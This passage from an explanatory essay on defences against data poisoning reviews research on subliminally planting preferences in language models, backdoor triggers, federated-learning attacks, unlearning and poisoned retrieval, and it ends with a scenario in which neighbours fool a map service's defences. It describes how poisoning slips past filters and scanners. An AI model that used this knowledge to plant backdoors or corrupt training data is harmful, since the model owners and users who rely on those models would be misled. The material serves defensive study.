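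*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested spectral signatures and ten other defences on training data for language models. The researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer briefly, then had it answer the 52,000 ordinary requests in a public training set, such as how to convert a temperature. They removed every answer that a keyword list or another language model flagged as related to Britain. Models trained on the remaining answers still named the United Kingdom as their favourite country far more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did.

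The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after each defence, for four different targets.

| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Spectral signatures | Filtering by a language model that knew about the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 72% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 65% | 55% | 22% |
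| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than removing a tenth of the data at random. The filtering model was given the target and the method but flagged at most 6 percent of the poisoned answers, about the same share as such filters flag by mistake in clean data. Rewording cut the attack's success by more than half for three of the four targets in this table, so Draganov and colleagues seem too pessimistic in calling its effect marginal. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

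Two features of the experiment made the filters' task especially hard. The researchers had already removed suspicious answers with the same language model that served as a filter, so it was bound to find few more. An attacker who knows the defence could do that too. But in the main tests every training example was poisoned, so a filter that looks for an unusual minority had no honest majority to compare it with. The attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. An outsider who supplies 1 percent of a dataset would therefore probably achieve little this way, though a contractor who supplies all of it could achieve a good deal more.

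### Training that tolerates false records

A defender can also leave suspicious records in the data and change the training method to reduce their effect. Jagielski and colleagues designed such a method, TRIM, along with their attacks on warfarin dosing. TRIM first fits the model to a random subset the size of the number of records the defender assumes are honest. Then it computes the residuals of all the records, keeps the same number with the smallest residuals, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

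Whether TRIM removes the false rainfall records depends on the subset it starts with. There were 100 honest records and ten false ones, and after ordinary training every record missed the line by 0.91 minutes. Suppose TRIM starts with a random 100 of the 110. If the subset leaves out even one false record, the slope is slightly lower, so the false records fit slightly worse than the honest ones. TRIM then discards all ten and finds the correct slope of 0. But in about 37 percent of cases, the subset contains all ten false records. The slope is then 0.92, the false records fit better than the honest ones, and TRIM keeps them. The service can avoid this by running TRIM from several random starts and choosing the result with the smallest total squared error, which is 0 for the correct line and 83 for the wrong one.

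TRIM also needs a good estimate of how many records are honest. If the service assumes 105 when only 100 are, five false records stay in, and even the best result has a slope of 0.83. Assuming too few is safer but discards honest records.

Some services never collect users' records. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a server averages. Robust aggregation replaces this average with something like a median, so one phone that sends enormous changes has little effect. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) evaded such rules by having all the attacker's devices shift their changes slightly in the same direction, within the normal variation among honest changes. By controlling a fifth of the devices, they cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50 percent.

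*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that an attacker is unlikely to control a large share of the devices in a service with millions of users. Simple defences worked well when the attacker controlled a more realistic share. This argument is weaker for a service that can't tell a phone from an emulator, since one server could imitate 1,000 cars on Waze.

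### Inspecting the finished model

NIST notes that poisoning that harms a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. To detect backdoors and targeted errors, defenders have to look for other traces.

Influence tracing estimates how much each training record contributed to a given output. One method compares the direction in which a record shifts the model's parameters with the direction that would make the output more likely. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used an influence-based filter to protect models that summarise texts. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the filter found 90.4 percent of the false examples. When the attacker chose examples with a wide range of influence, the filter found only 73.8 percent and missed almost three times as many.

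A second check, which tests how fragile a model becomes when someone alters its input, still identified every poisoned model, but the average score of 8.1 was only slightly above the threshold of 7.5. The same researchers designed both the defences and the attacks on them, so an independent attacker might do better.

Backdoor scanners try to find the trigger. For each class in an image classifier, one method looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to that class. If a few pixels are enough for one class and all the others need much larger changes, the model probably has a backdoor. A trigger that covers the whole picture would be harder to find this way.

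*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that several methods often removed backdoors from models trained on MNIST's handwritten digits at poisoning rates of 0.5 to 5 percent. On ImageNet, a large collection of detailed photographs, most defences were fragile even at low poisoning rates. Many earlier studies also didn't report how well the attack worked without a defence, so readers can't tell how much the defence achieved.

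Language models are harder to scan because a trigger can be almost any phrase. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger and then checks prompts for it. The method recognised poisoned prompts with 89 to 100 percent accuracy in five models. An accurate description also helped remove the backdoors without much damage, whereas an older repair method reduced one model's score on a general knowledge test from 40 to 12 percent. But all five models were known to have backdoors. It is harder to tell whether an unfamiliar model has one, because a clean model might also describe a trigger when asked, even though it has none.

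Asking the model directly also worked in the simplest cases. When Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to a model with a planted preference for Reagan, a second model flagged a problem every time. It also flagged one in 30 percent of tests on a clean model, so a positive result is weak evidence of poisoning. The method did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

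### Removing what the model has learned

Retraining a model without the false records removes their influence completely if the developer finds them all. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the finished model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned records, which a real developer would rarely have. None of the eight could undo every type of attack in the study.

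In one test of unlearning, researchers added random noise to some training examples and kept a copy of it. The noise was too faint to see in a picture or to affect accuracy much, but training on these examples leaves a slight correlation between the model and the noise. If unlearning has worked, the model should be no more correlated with that noise than with new noise. The test needs only one training run, while some older tests need hundreds. It can also reveal leftover influence in a model that no longer makes obvious errors.

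*MUBox* (2025) likewise found that the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type of attack, even when the developer had identified the poison.

Even full retraining can fail to undo data poisoning if developers find only some of the false records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which researchers manipulated 1 percent of the training data. Removing 80 percent of the manipulated records and retraining the model did not eliminate their effect. In a training set of 50,000 records, that would leave 100 false ones.

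Selective Synaptic Dampening is an unlearning method that weakens the parameters that matter most for the records to be forgotten. It removed a simple backdoor even when given only a tenth of the manipulated records. This may be because all the records in such an attack share a trigger, which a few of them are enough to reveal. Unrelated false facts wouldn't have this weakness. The method makes models less accurate, but Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

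Attackers can also target the unlearning process. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues, who designed records that, when deleted, push the unlearning method's error above its permitted limit and force the developer to retrain the whole model. Someone who can submit records and then demand their deletion under privacy law could use this to raise a company's costs.

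### When several pages have one source

A developer can correct a retrieved falsehood by removing the page it came from, but only after somebody notices it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic alternative that relies on agreement among pages. A language model answers from each retrieved page separately and the answers are then combined, so a planted page can affect only one of them. If eight honest pages report that a bridge is open and two planted pages report that it is closed, the combined answer is that it is open. Voting can't help if an attacker fills every place in the search results, as PoisonedRAG does with its five documents.

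Agreement between web pages is evidence only if the pages are independent. Suppose one site invents a bridge closure and six others copy it, while three honest pages report that the bridge is open. The closure leads seven to three if you count pages, but trails three to one if you count original sources. The Pravda network is full of such copies. Software can easily find word-for-word copies, but translating or rewording a copy hides it, and a language model can reword an article for almost nothing.

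Genuine news also spreads by copying. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report, and a system that counts original sources would count them as one source. It would then have trouble confirming a true story that only one agency had covered.

A rule that requires three independent sources also fails in data voids. If the council is the only source for this morning's roadworks, an assistant following the rule can't mention them. For such questions, it's probably better to decide in advance which source to trust and check its signature, although a false notice sent from the council's own account would still pass the check.

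Developers can also check a model's answers against a store of established facts. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a method that flags implausible answers using biomedical knowledge graphs (databases of how things such as drugs and diseases are related). This may work well for questions about a well-known drug, but such databases don't cover very recent events, such as roadworks that began this morning.

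### What organisations use and what the rules require

In 2020, most companies had few of these defences. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations most often named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most.

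*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that organisations had put more defences in place if they had encountered threats or expected to become a target. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume attackers have information they would seldom get in practice.

A newer survey by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, covered only 12 professionals, too few to show whether things have improved. Those with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The paper's text links concern to education in privacy but not to work experience, while its table shows the reverse.

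These surveys are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often attacks happen, because a company without tools for detecting poisoning can't know whether anyone has tried it.

Official guidance is mostly voluntary. NIST describes its guidelines, which classify attacks and list possible countermeasures, as voluntary. *AI Data Security* (2025) deals more specifically with protecting data and covers risks from the data supply chain, poisoned data and drift (gradual changes in the data). The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued it on 22 May 2025 with two other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Its main recommendations include digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's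 *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, one of the other US agencies, only "encouraged" organisations to review the guidance.

These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Signatures and hash checks reliably detect altered files. Tracking provenance from a sensor to a finished model is still mainly a recommendation as a defence against poisoning. Wikipedia's proposed delay rests on an estimate from past edits, and the method of linking phones that have met has been tested on roads and in a simulation, but not in a working service. Researchers have tested filters, robust training and unlearning much more extensively, and have found ways past many of them.

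Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning and recommends combining several. This is plausible, and the summarisation experiment gives it some support, because the filter missed a quarter of the poison but the check on the finished model still worked. However, layers that share an assumption can fail together, as Koh and colleagues showed with attacks that passed all five filters.

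Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become part of the data for later operation. The Act doesn't prescribe particular methods, so a developer could comply by using a filter that an informed attacker can evade.

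These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A map that only advises drivers probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a safety component in a system that manages road traffic would.

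### A layout for the travel-time service

The small map service could combine several inexpensive measures. Nobody has tested this combination, but each measure stops an attack that some of the others would miss.

| Layer | Attack it stops | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The app signs each report with a key stored on the phone | Reports filed in other users' names | A real phone that reports a false position |
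| The service counts one crossing per phone per day and rejects impossible speeds | One phone that files hundreds of crossings | Many phones |
| A phone counts only after a month of use near other phones | A server that imitates 1,000 new cars | Patient people with real phones |
| The live map needs three slow phones to show a jam, and training skips any jam that a car drove through at normal speed | Lasting damage from a cart full of phones on a road with some traffic | Slow phones that never create a jam on the map |
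| Training waits a week and uses the median crossing time | A minority of false records, however extreme | A majority at a quiet hour |
| A company car tests some roads each week, and the service checks each road's prediction separately | An error on one busy road that overall accuracy would hide | Roads and hours that nobody tests |
| The assistant takes closures only from the council's signed notices | Planted pages and copied stories | A false notice from the council's own account |

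The service should also keep dated copies of its training data. If it later finds false records, it can retrain its small model overnight without them, so it doesn't need unlearning. Some layers of defence also give attackers new openings. For example, a fake car that reports a high speed could make the training skip a real jam, which is another reason to require a month of normal use.

Four neighbours who want less traffic in their lane could still get past every layer of defence. Suppose only three drivers with the app use the lane between five and six in the morning. Each neighbour has had the app for years and cycles down the lane once during that hour, with navigation set to "car". They ride ten minutes apart, so no jam appears on the live map. Their phones, accounts and positions are real, and a car could go that slowly. They supply four of the seven records, so the median is a cyclist's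 time. A week later, the model predicts slow traffic in the lane and the service starts to send drivers elsewhere, which leaves even fewer honest records. The service could put a traffic counter beside the lane, but that would be expensive for three drivers an hour, and the neighbours could tamper with it.
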